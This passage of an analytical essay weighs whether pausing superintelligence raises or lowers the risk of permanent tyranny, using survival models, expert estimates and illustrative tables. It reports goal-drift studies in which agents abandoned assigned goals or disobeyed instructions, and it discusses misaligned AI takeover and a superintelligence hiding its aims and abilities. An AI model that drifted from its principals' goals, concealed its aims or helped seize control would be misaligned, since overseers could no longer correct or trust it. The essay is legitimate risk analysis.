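| Coup or split among the powerful | Partly: plotting becomes riskier, but people still run the machines | Yes, if loyal AI does every essential job |
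| Mass revolt | Partly: police can stop some protests early | Yes, on the same condition |
| Death of the ruler | Hardly at all | Yes, by ending ageing or giving power to an AI with the ruler's aims |
| Economic failure | Perhaps a little, through higher output | Mostly: the regime would no longer have to pay human supporters |
| Reform or mistakes by rulers | A little, if rulers get and take better advice | Mistakes, mostly; reform only if rulers fix their own values |
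| New technology | No: research outside AI continues | Perhaps, at technological maturity |

Suppose that each of the seven causes has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year. Removing six of them would make the regime much safer, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be under 1 per cent. Pre-superintelligent AI probably cannot remove even one. Superintelligence might remove them all, though every "yes" in the last column depends on AI staying loyal or on no outside power being able to interfere.

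### Does anything last forever?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson objects that a thing can be immortal and still change. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it still degrades over time. He adds that immortality wouldn't produce a world ruler, since immortal beings could go on competing. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to working, the one in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he considers that unlikely.

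The comparison with firms is not very strong, because firms change largely when their staff and competitors do. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would have no competitors and could reset its AI workers. The point about software is harder to answer. An unchanged program can stop working because the systems around it have changed. A mind stored in 2050 might also be useless in the year 50,000, unless the regime had kept the world from changing very much.

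Hanson adds that any ruler of Earth would meet aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. He is right, but no human being we have reason to worry about could recover from a tyranny that lasted that long.

Hanson also criticises MacAskill's remedy, which is for humanity to reflect at length before making anything permanent and to limit competition between countries in the meantime. He fears that a central power strong enough to do this could itself lock in values permanently. A body that enforced a worldwide pause would be open to the same objection.

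Holden Karnofsky had suggested that this century might be the most important in history, partly because advanced AI could lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he doubts this argument. He thinks technology could remove ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and much of the disorder that limits governments today, but he sees no particular reason why it would end military competition between societies.

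Competition between countries might still end. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months in AI could amount to several centuries of scientific progress, enough for one country to overtake the rest for good. He also suggests that the great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to leave one another alone. He is far from confident about any of this.

If competition continues, people may still not be free to choose their future. Karnofsky thinks it might fill the galaxy with beings that do little except work and fight for resources. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that nobody chose the rise of agriculture, which spread through competitive pressure. He argues that only world government, strong cooperation between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent a future that almost nobody would have chosen. But world government and a strong defensive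 advantage would also help a tyranny last.

### Do AI systems keep their aims?

Tests of current models give some evidence about goal drift, though only over hours or days. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests of whether agents kept to an assigned goal while their environment pushed them towards another. Every agent tested drifted more on long tasks that required it to adapt under this pressure.

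Newer agents drift less from their goals. In a stock-trading simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they kept trying to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits even under pressure to do something else. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the original goal.

In these experiments, the agents drifted because of what they had read during the task, so a restart would clear the drift. This supports resetting AI often. But the hedge-fund result also shows a problem with resets. Someone has to tell a fresh copy what has happened since its creation, and if drifted systems brief it, the copy may drift too. Briefing several copies in different ways would help only if at least some of the briefings were sound.

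A regime that only gives instructions to an existing model might also find that the model disobeys orders that conflict with values it acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when the pressure to do so appealed to a safety-related value such as privacy or security. GPT-5 mini drifted most towards such values, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Similar disobedience to a dictator's orders would be good for the dictator's subjects, but the dictator could try to train out the values that caused it.

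Today's models would also make poor substitutes for a founder's personality. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Wu (2026) ran 2,008 simulated conversations with AI companions based on four models. None reliably kept its assigned role and remembered the relationship. They correctly answered only 44 per cent of questions about how the conversations had unfolded, and were barely better than chance at recalling the user's situation. No memory system Wu tested consistently solved the problem.

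A ruler who had to rely on today's methods for inspecting an AI's internals to catch drift could not be sure that an AI police force would stay loyal for even ten years. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a full understanding of how such models work, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. The team is also concerned that models increasingly think without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor from their outputs. Better methods may come, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for a long period of research.

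All these doubts are stronger for a regime that has only pre-superintelligent AI. Such a regime still has foreign rivals and cannot fall back on thousands of loyal human-level copies when one system goes wrong.

However, a worldwide pause would help such a regime by stopping others from building AI better than its own. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that a dominant institution might have to ban such AI. Scientists could still invent other things that threatened the regime unless it stopped their research too.

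## Could a regime hold on until superintelligence arrives?

A regime with only today's AI cannot protect itself for a thousand years against everything that might bring it down, but it may not have to secure all that time at once. If it can stay in power for a decade, it can use that decade to make its hold on power more secure for the next two, and better technology may arrive before it falls.

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a hypothetical world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who at first only want to stay in office may later lock in particular laws or values too, even without a long-term plan.

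The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. Because MacAskill expects AGI within years or decades, he thinks a group could probably reach escape velocity already. A long pause would weaken that argument, because the group would have to survive longer before AGI could help it.

### How fast does the risk have to fall?

Each of these periods is a term, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the chances that the regime falls in each term if it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving *n* terms is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If every *p* is 20 per cent, this is 11 per cent after ten terms and about 1 per cent after twenty, and it tends to zero as *n* grows.

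If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves each term, the chance of survival never drops below about 65 per cent. In other words, about 65 per cent of such regimes would never fall. The first four terms, with MacAskill's lengths, would look like this:

| Term | Chance of falling during it | Equivalent annual hazard | Chance of surviving to its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 20% | 1 in 45 | 80% |
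| Years 11–30 | 10% | 1 in 190 | 72% |
| Years 31–70 | 5% | 1 in 780 | 68% |
| Years 71–150 | 2.5% | 1 in 3,200 | 67% |

A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its successive chances of falling add up to a finite sum. Here they add up to 40 per cent (20 + 10 + 5 + …). The chance of ever falling cannot exceed that sum, so at least 60 per cent of these regimes must last forever. If the sum is infinite, every regime eventually falls, because the chance of survival is never more than *e* raised to the power of minus the sum. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the equivalent condition for a hazard that changes continuously, which is that the cumulative hazard stays bounded.

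So a regime may not last indefinitely even if each term is safer than the last. Suppose the chances of falling in successive terms are 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The chance of surviving *n* terms is then 4/(*n* + 4), which is 29 per cent after ten terms and under 4 per cent after a hundred.

A regime could still last an extremely long time without meeting the condition. If its first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, ten terms add up to 10,230 years. Even with a 20 per cent risk of falling in every term, the regime would have an 11 per cent chance of lasting that long. Future generations would have little reason to care that it was bound to fall eventually.

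The hard part is making the risk fall so quickly. Because each term is twice as long as the last but carries half the risk, the annual risk has to fall by about three-quarters each time. By the fourth term, it is far lower than anyone could confirm from the historical record.

### Do regimes become safer with age?

Some evidence suggests that power becomes more secure with time. *Time and Power in Africa* (Bienen and van de Walle, 1989) found that African leaders were less likely to lose power the longer they had held it. Time in power predicted this risk better than anything else, and the characteristics of the country or the leader made little difference.

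But this pattern can appear even if no regime becomes more secure. Imagine 200 regimes, half with a constant 10 per cent chance of falling each year and half with a constant 1 per cent chance. Their average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After thirty years, about 4 of the fragile regimes and 74 of the sturdy ones remain, so the average risk has dropped to about 1.5 per cent. Ord calls this winnowing. He shows that it can make the average risk fall even when each case is becoming more fragile, as long as this happens slowly enough. In the example, the average can never drop below 1 per cent, so every regime eventually falls. A lasting regime would have to become safer itself, and it is hard to tell from a record of survivors whether any has.

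Over longer periods, states seem to become more vulnerable. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then stabilised. Possible causes include environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth for a few. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the sample covered 324 states over five millennia, and a few lasted much longer than usual because the risk levelled off. But a state would have a chance of lasting forever only if the risk kept falling towards zero.

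These results may not apply to a modern dictatorship, because premodern states had no AI and a state can outlive many regimes. The two studies are still compatible, since a leader may become more secure over twenty years while the state decays over two hundred. That would be enough to outlast a pause but not to rule permanently.

### What could lower the risk without new technology?

In its first decades, a new regime can protect itself by removing rivals, putting loyal judges in the courts, rewriting the constitution and extending its existing surveillance to every province. Eventually most of the population will never have known another government. But many of these measures work only once. After a ruler has abolished term limits and closed every independent newspaper, those steps can't reduce the risk any further. To keep halving the risk, the regime would have to keep finding new ways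 to protect itself.

Some measures that help a regime hold on also weaken it later. Seizing businesses to reward supporters may secure loyalty now but damage the economy that funds it, and purges leave fewer capable officials to handle the next crisis.

Successions are a particular problem because longer terms contain more of them. The eighth term in MacAskill's sequence would last 1,280 years and, with a new ruler every twenty years, include 64 successions. For the risk to keep halving on schedule, the chance of falling during the whole term could be only about 0.16 per cent, so each succession could have no more than about a 1-in-41,000 chance of ending the regime. The 6 per cent rate of coups in years when dictators died in office is far higher, even if many of those coups failed or left the regime in place.

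Without technology that removes the need for successions, the risk seems unlikely to keep falling for long enough. It might still fall for thirty or fifty years, and whether that is enough depends on how long the pause lasts.

### If the pause ends

A regime that expects the pause to end needs only to survive until then and obtain superintelligence. In the table's example, such a regime has a 72 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. After that, AI that could do every essential job might keep its institutions going indefinitely.

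Even if weaker AI kept the regime in power until superintelligence arrived, the final lock-in would still depend on superintelligence, so it would not strictly be delay-period lock-in. But people might lose their last realistic chance to prevent it during the pause.

MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives a more benign example. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States builds superintelligence first and uses AI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future without knowing anything about AI. For most of those 250 years, nobody could have said their values were locked in.

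Surviving the pause would not guarantee that a regime got superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 72 per cent chance of surviving, then a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence before its rivals, and then a 50 per cent chance that the AI obeys it. The chance that all three happen is 12 per cent. The chance of beating rivals would vary a great deal between regimes. A poor dictatorship with few AI chips would have little hope, while a government that helped to enforce the pause would know what its rivals had and might be able to choose when the race restarted.

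A longer pause makes it less likely that any particular regime will still be there at the end. Since 1946, autocracies have had an average chance of about 5 per cent of ending in any given year. At that rate, an autocracy has an 86 per cent chance of lasting three years but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. However, a regime that falls often gives way to another autocracy, which might be in power when the pause ends.

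### If the regime keeps the pause going

A ruler might instead decide that superintelligence is too dangerous to allow, because a rival could build it first or the ruler's own AI could disobey. The pause might last as long as the regime if the ruler could block any decision to end it.

In that case no later technology would rescue the regime, so it would have to satisfy the finite-sum condition with pre-superintelligent AI alone, while still facing coups and successions. If it succeeded, that would be true delay-period lock-in, but this is much harder than surviving for thirty years.

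Enforcing the pause could also create new enemies among the scientists and officials the regime relied on. Secret projects get easier as training becomes more efficient, so the regime would have to police research ever more strictly.

The ruler might also have a personal reason to end the pause. MacAskill points out that technology for indefinite lifespans would give rulers more reason to hold on to power, because they could enjoy it for longer. But if that technology depends on superintelligence, a ruler who maintains the pause will die without it. An ageing dictator might therefore enforce the pause for decades and then secretly build superintelligence to stay alive, accepting a risk that a younger ruler would not.

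### Could one country's regime shape the world's future?

MacAskill's example starts with a world government, which has no foreign rivals. A regime that controls one country cannot maintain the pause if another country defects. If a rival built superintelligence first, it might overthrow the regime or impose a permanent order of its own, and either way the regime's efforts to secure the next forty years would have achieved little.

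Even so, one country's regime could matter for the whole world. MacAskill says the country could later dominate the others or keep a stable share of world power. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, because even a small lead could soon become decisive. A regime that was ahead when the pause ended could therefore go from ruling one country to dominating the world within a few years.

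A regime with a stable share of the world's resources would control only part of the future. If it held a tenth forever and everyone else stayed free, humanity would lose roughly a tenth of its prospects, which is still an enormous loss. Its rivals might even help make its share permanent. MacAskill suggests that countries could sign treaties enforced by AGI, with every military and police AI on both sides built to uphold them. A democracy might sign such a treaty to avoid a war, and the treaty might also protect the dictatorship on the other side.

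A reader's comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises the opposite possibility, that several long-lived powers with conflicting values might keep fighting until some destroyed the others. Something like natural selection would then decide the future. Both outcomes require superintelligence or something close to it. During a pause, rivals would probably remain able to threaten one another, so a regime in a single country could not count on keeping even its own share.

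### Short pauses that people can renew

MacAskill mainly wants to show that the same process could benefit humanity. A little time to think could lead people to take more, until they reached what he calls viatopia, a society on track for something close to the best possible future. If the leading country stops developing more advanced AI for one month as an intelligence explosion begins, its leaders may decide at the end of the month that they need another, and then several more. They would make each decision with up-to-date information and advice from much better AI than exists today.

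He applies the idea to government too. Once human-level AI is safe, the leading country could invite representatives of every nation to spend a month writing a constitution for the new world. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it.

Compared with a ban lasting decades, a one-month pause is much easier to arrange, and the leading country could probably arrange one alone. But it could keep renewing the pause alone only while its lead lasted. After that, it would need its rivals' agreement and a way to check that they kept to it.

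In a comment on MacAskill's post, Jacob Watts argues that the two processes are not really alike. The rulers in the first example always want to stay in power, and each success gives them more means to do so. Reformers are supposed to change their minds as they go, so it is less clear why each period of reflection should lead to a longer one. That would happen only if more reflection really is a good idea and people get better at recognising this.

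This is a strong objection to treating the two as mirror images. A pause that leaders had a 90 per cent chance of renewing each month would have only a 28 per cent chance of getting through twelve renewals. But reformers don't need the pause to last forever. If they learn enough in six months to go ahead safely, it has succeeded, whereas a ruler who loses power after six months has failed.

Watts also points out that a series of constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then much longer could itself be a gradual lock-in. The people who wrote the temporary constitution might use their year in office to make sure they also wrote the next one. MacAskill's proposal would be safer if each constitution expired automatically and different people negotiated its replacement.

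Another commenter, OscarD, argues that people who want rapid progress may oppose a one-month pause because they see it as the start of a very long one, especially if its supporters openly say that it could be. OscarD doesn't think supporters should hide the possibility. A firm limit on the number of renewals might reassure opponents, but it would also force a decision on a fixed date, whether or not anyone yet knew how to build superintelligence safely.

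## Which path carries the greater risk of lock-in?

Whether to extend a pause, by a month or by a decade, depends on the benefits and drawbacks of the extra time. Nobody can measure either precisely, but rough estimates at least show which assumptions matter most.

### When is another year worth the wait?

Bostrom and Carlsmith use essentially the same rule: another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than it increases other risks. They differ over which other risks to count.

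Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because ageing and disease will kill everyone now living unless something changes. In his model, the average person alive today has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, launching would lengthen the average life if its chance of killing everyone were below 97 per cent.

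The answer changes once waiting can make superintelligence safer. Suppose that launching it today would kill everyone with probability *p*, and that research lowers *p* at a proportional rate *r* per year. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying now and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting is better as long as

*rp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

The left side is how much the risk falls in a year. On the right, *m*₀(1 − *p*) is the chance of dying that year and so missing a launch that would have gone well, and *m*₁ is a small correction for the extra year of ordinary life.

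Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent, or one in forty. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75 per cent, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Carlsmith's figure suits a short delay better, because someone with forty years left is unlikely to die in the next few. It would be too low for a long delay, since the people now alive would grow old.

Carlsmith also applies the rule to civilisation as a whole. The downside of waiting is then the risk of other existential catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which Carlsmith puts at 0.1 per cent a year. Binder (2021) derives this version formally in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. The results below assume that launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk and that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

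| Whose loss counts | Yearly risk from waiting | Launch when the risk falls to | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 19% | 9 |
| People alive now, Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 6% | 20 |
| Humanity's whole future | 0.1% | 1% | 38 |

Much depends on how fast research lowers the risk, which nobody knows. Bostrom expects the quickest progress in the first months after AGI-capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly, and much slower progress later. Carlsmith calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, and thinks this is easy to achieve for several years but perhaps not for decades. The same threshold limits how long delay remains worthwhile. If the risk is already down to 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, another year of delay lowers it by only 0.1 percentage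 points, and other dangers cancel out that gain.

Binder also points out that a government that fears its own destruction will accept a greater risk than humanity should. If it put that danger at 1 per cent a year, it would, under the same rule, launch at a risk of about 9 per cent. A safety technique that lowered the risk from 15 to 8 per cent could therefore prompt this government to launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent.

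In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis ignores future generations and misrepresents what living people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to a thousand. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom never mentions. Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

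The version of Binder's model for civilisation includes future generations but treats survival as success. The model leaves out fates worse than extinction and does not distinguish between better and worse futures, so a world that avoids extinction but ends up under a permanent tyranny would count as having realised its potential.

### Adding lock-in to the rule

To account for tyranny, let *b* be the yearly risk of other existential catastrophes and *l* the yearly chance of an unrecoverable lock-in during the pause. Let *s* be how bad that lock-in would be compared with extinction, where *s* = 1 means equally bad. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than about *b* + *sl*.

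With *b* at 0.1 per cent and *l* at 0.5 per cent, a year's research has to lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points if lock-in and extinction are equally bad, by 1.1 points if lock-in is twice as bad, and by 0.35 points if it is half as bad. This slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because some of the futures lost during the pause would have been lost anyway.

The rule still does not account for how a year's delay can change who is in power when superintelligence arrives. Those people may use it to make their power permanent.

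### What estimates are there?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *l*. The closest is Bryan Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, this is about 0.005 per cent a year. At that rate, a ten-year pause would carry a risk of only 0.05 per cent.

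The present risk may well be higher, because Caplan did not count AI among the technologies that could stabilise tyranny, and a thousand-year average can be low even if a few decades are very dangerous. Even his 25 per cent figure for a world with only one country averages only 0.03 per cent a year. On Econlib, Caplan mentioned the "complexity and guesswork" involved and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global dangers would end in totalitarianism.

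80,000 Hours estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century, in a profile that seems to date from about 2024. It multiplies three guesses:

- a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible;
- a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group then tries it;
- a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds.

The result is about 0.3 per cent, or 0.003 per cent a year. The second guess looks low, given how many rulers have tried to stay in power for life. If someone were certain to try, the total would be four times as high, but still only a little over 1 per cent. The third guess is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist.

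Other estimates are much higher but concern events that need not be permanent. In a July 2025 interview, published as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025) and The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years at about 10 per cent, or about 2 per cent based on political trends alone. He presents the higher figure, equivalent to 0.35 per cent a year, as a guess. It depends on AI continuing to improve quickly, which a pause would prevent.

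The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI advances rapidly by 2030, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay at about two. For an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gives a 10 per cent chance if AI advances rapidly and 2 per cent if it advances slowly.

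These answers come from a panel rather than one person, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100. Slow progress also differs from a pause, and a democracy that becomes authoritarian may recover.

The estimates that address permanence are very small, and the larger ones address something else. None of them are based on data from anything like a pause.

### An illustrative comparison

This example uses invented numbers to show how the risks combine. On the fast path, people build superintelligence soon, with a 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI takes over. If it doesn't, there is a 15 per cent chance that the people who control the aligned AI lock in a bad order. On the slow path, people wait ten years, with a 0.5 per cent chance of lock-in each year. The risk of AI takeover then falls to 10 per cent, and the risk of lock-in by the people who control the aligned AI falls to 12 per cent.

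| | Fast path | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in during the delay | None | 4.9% |
| Misaligned takeover, if the future is still open | 20% | 10% |
| Bad order under aligned AI, if there is no takeover | 15% | 12% |
| Chance of some permanent loss | 32% | 25% |

The fast path has a 68 per cent chance of keeping the future open (0.8 × 0.85), and the delay has about a 75 per cent chance (0.995^10 × 0.9 × 0.88). Including Carlsmith's 0.1 per cent a year for other catastrophes would lower the delay's chance by less than one percentage point.

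Suppose instead that the delay leaves worse rulers in charge, so that the chance of a bad order under aligned AI is 30 per cent rather than 12. The total risk for the delay rises to about 40 per cent, and going fast is safer. The two paths are equally risky when the chance of a bad order under aligned AI after the delay is about 21 per cent. In this example, waiting can therefore be safer even if it leads to somewhat more dangerous rulers than the fast path does.

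Lock-in during the pause has much less influence on the result. Removing it entirely would lower the total for the delay by only about four points, while the change in rulers raises it by fifteen. With other yearly chances of lock-in during the pause, the results are:

| Yearly chance of lock-in | Total loss if the later chance of a bad order is 12% | Total loss if it is 30% | Later chance at which the paths are equal |
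|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (Caplan's average) | 21% | 37% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 40% | 21% |
| 1% | 28% | 43% | 16% |
| 1.5% | 32% | 46% | 12% |
| 2% | 35% | 49% | 8% |

Even with the better rulers, the delay loses its advantage once the risk of lock-in during the pause reaches about 1.5 per cent a year. At a little over 2 per cent, it does as much damage as the worse rulers do. Both rates seem too high for a ten-year pause. Davidson guesses that the risk of a coup in the United States is 0.35 per cent a year while AI is still improving. A coup in one country falls far short of permanent control of the world, so even 0.5 per cent a year is probably too high an estimate for lock-in.

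A longer pause gives the yearly risk more time to accumulate. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of lock-in over thirty years is 14 per cent. If the later risks stayed at 10 and 12 per cent, the total would be 32 per cent, the same as on the fast path. The extra twenty years would be worthwhile only if they made superintelligence safer still. If they cut the risk of misaligned takeover to 5 per cent, the total would be 28 per cent, which is still higher than with a ten-year pause.

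The comparison also depends on how much alignment research achieves. If ten years of it lowered the risk of takeover from 20 per cent to only 15, delay with the better rulers would still carry the lower risk, at 29 per cent. But the two paths would be equally risky if delay had a 16 per cent chance of producing a bad order, barely above the fast path's 15, so almost any worsening of the rulers would make delay the riskier path.

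### Who would be in power when the pause ended?

The choice between 12 and 30 per cent therefore matters more than any estimate of lock-in during the pause, and the evidence on it is mixed. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the world has lost all the democratic gains made since 1978, and that most people live in autocracies. If this decline continues for ten years, more of the governments that could build superintelligence after a pause may be autocratic. Carlsmith adds that restraint could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones.

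The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, however, associate rapid AI progress with danger to democracy. They do not expect large democracies to collapse by default. *AI-enabled coups* likewise attributes the new danger mainly to AI that is more broadly capable than people, and a pause would postpone such AI. Carlsmith thinks it is far from obvious whether some forms of restraint reduce or increase the risks from concentrated power.

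A fast path does not guarantee good rulers either. Davidson worries that the United States does little to regulate AI companies and does a poor job of constraining its president, when these companies and the president are the most likely to control the first superintelligence there. Davidson also thinks the outcome depends on how many people seize power and what they are like. Ten people would be bad but better than one, because they would have to compromise and would be less likely to all be psychopaths. It also matters how competent they are and whether they are willing to let people with other values flourish.

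A pause could change how concentrated power is without changing the form of government. Over ten years, debate might produce laws that divide control of superintelligence among several institutions, or purges might leave one person in charge of a country that was already a dictatorship.

### How do the possible losses differ?

The possible losses differ considerably in how far they extend and whether anyone could undo them, but the example so far has treated every permanent loss as equally bad.

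| | Entrenchment during a pause | Rulers with aligned superintelligence | Misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Probably decades; longer only if the risk of collapse keeps falling | Possibly millions of years | Permanent for humanity |
| Severity | Repression of people living under the regime | Possibly repression of far more people, and of AI systems | Extinction or loss of all power |
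| Reach | Probably one country or alliance | Possibly the world and beyond | The world and beyond |
| Warning signs | Often visible in politics | Fewer, if loyal AI or secret projects replace human supporters | Perhaps none |
| Chance of reversal | Considerable while rivals, successions and revolts remain | Very small once the regime is secure | Almost none |

The first column describes the entrenchment that today's AI could plausibly support. The 0.5 per cent a year covers only the rare cases that are permanent. A regime that outlasts the pause but is not permanent contributes instead to the later figures of 12 or 30 per cent, and lock-in escape velocity may do most of its harm this way.

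80,000 Hours considers stable totalitarianism as bad as extinction or worse, though other people would prefer almost any surviving civilisation to extinction. 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility of digital totalitarianism, in which a state mistreats AI systems whose welfare deserves moral concern. If such a state could create them in enormous numbers, superintelligence could give oppression far more victims as well as make it last longer.

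The effect on the example is large. Here 100 means certain extinction, and misaligned takeover counts as equally bad.

| Bad human order compared with extinction | Fast path | Delay, better rulers | Delay, worse rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 26 | 17 | 25 |
| Equally bad | 32 | 25 | 40 |
| Twice as bad | 44 | 40 | 71 |

People who consider permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction should slightly prefer the delay even with the worse rulers. For those who consider it twice as bad, the delay is only slightly better than no delay with the better rulers, and disastrous with the worse ones. People who agree on every probability may therefore still disagree about a pause.

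The severity of lock-in also depends on how much of the world it covers. 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future is to take over one powerful country and entrench itself there. Davidson describes a future in which the United States stays democratic while China uses AI to become a dictatorship indefinitely, and calls this a permanent loss for the world. That loss would still be smaller than a global tyranny, so equating it with extinction would exaggerate it.

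People would probably see entrenchment coming more easily during a pause. Davidson suggests watching for familiar signs such as unfair elections, censorship and pressure on the press, and checking whether anyone oversees the use of AI to design weapons. But the signs may be faint. Qureshi summarises the view of Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, that AI could concentrate power without a coup. Elections and courts would still exist but would lose their effect once elites no longer needed people to carry out large projects. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours expects such concentration to reinforce itself, which makes early detection more valuable.

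A misaligned superintelligence might give no warning because, as Häggström points out, it could hide both its aims and its intelligence. He sees growing evidence that today's models are beginning to develop the situational awareness this would take. People who waited for a clear sign might get one only after they had lost the ability to respond.

### The case for each path

The best argument for waiting is that it may greatly reduce the danger of permanent tyranny, the largest and least reversible danger, with only modest downsides. Regimes with today's AI still face rivals, revolts and successions, so people could recover from most of the entrenchment that might occur during a pause. A ruler with aligned superintelligence might face none of these. Going fast also brings this danger forward, before societies have had time to decide who should control such a system. The first few years of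 waiting are likely to help most, because researchers will tackle the easiest problems first and the risk from a short wait has little time to build up.

The best argument for going sooner is that autocrats could still be in office when development resumes, even if no world government arises during the pause. Democracy is already losing ground, and enforcing the pause may have given these rulers better surveillance and knowledge of their rivals' projects. Alignment research would then make their rule more secure, because the methods that stop AI from disobeying its makers also help a dictator. About 170,000 people would also die each day of the pause, and superintelligence might have saved many of them.

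Anyone arguing that a pause carries the greater risk of lock-in has to show that those who would control superintelligence after a pause are more dangerous than those who would control it today, by enough to outweigh the progress made on alignment in the meantime. This could be true if an autocracy gradually gained AI chips and talent during the pause, or if democracies failed to use its first years to limit their own leaders' power. If democracies did use the time well, the comparison would favour waiting.
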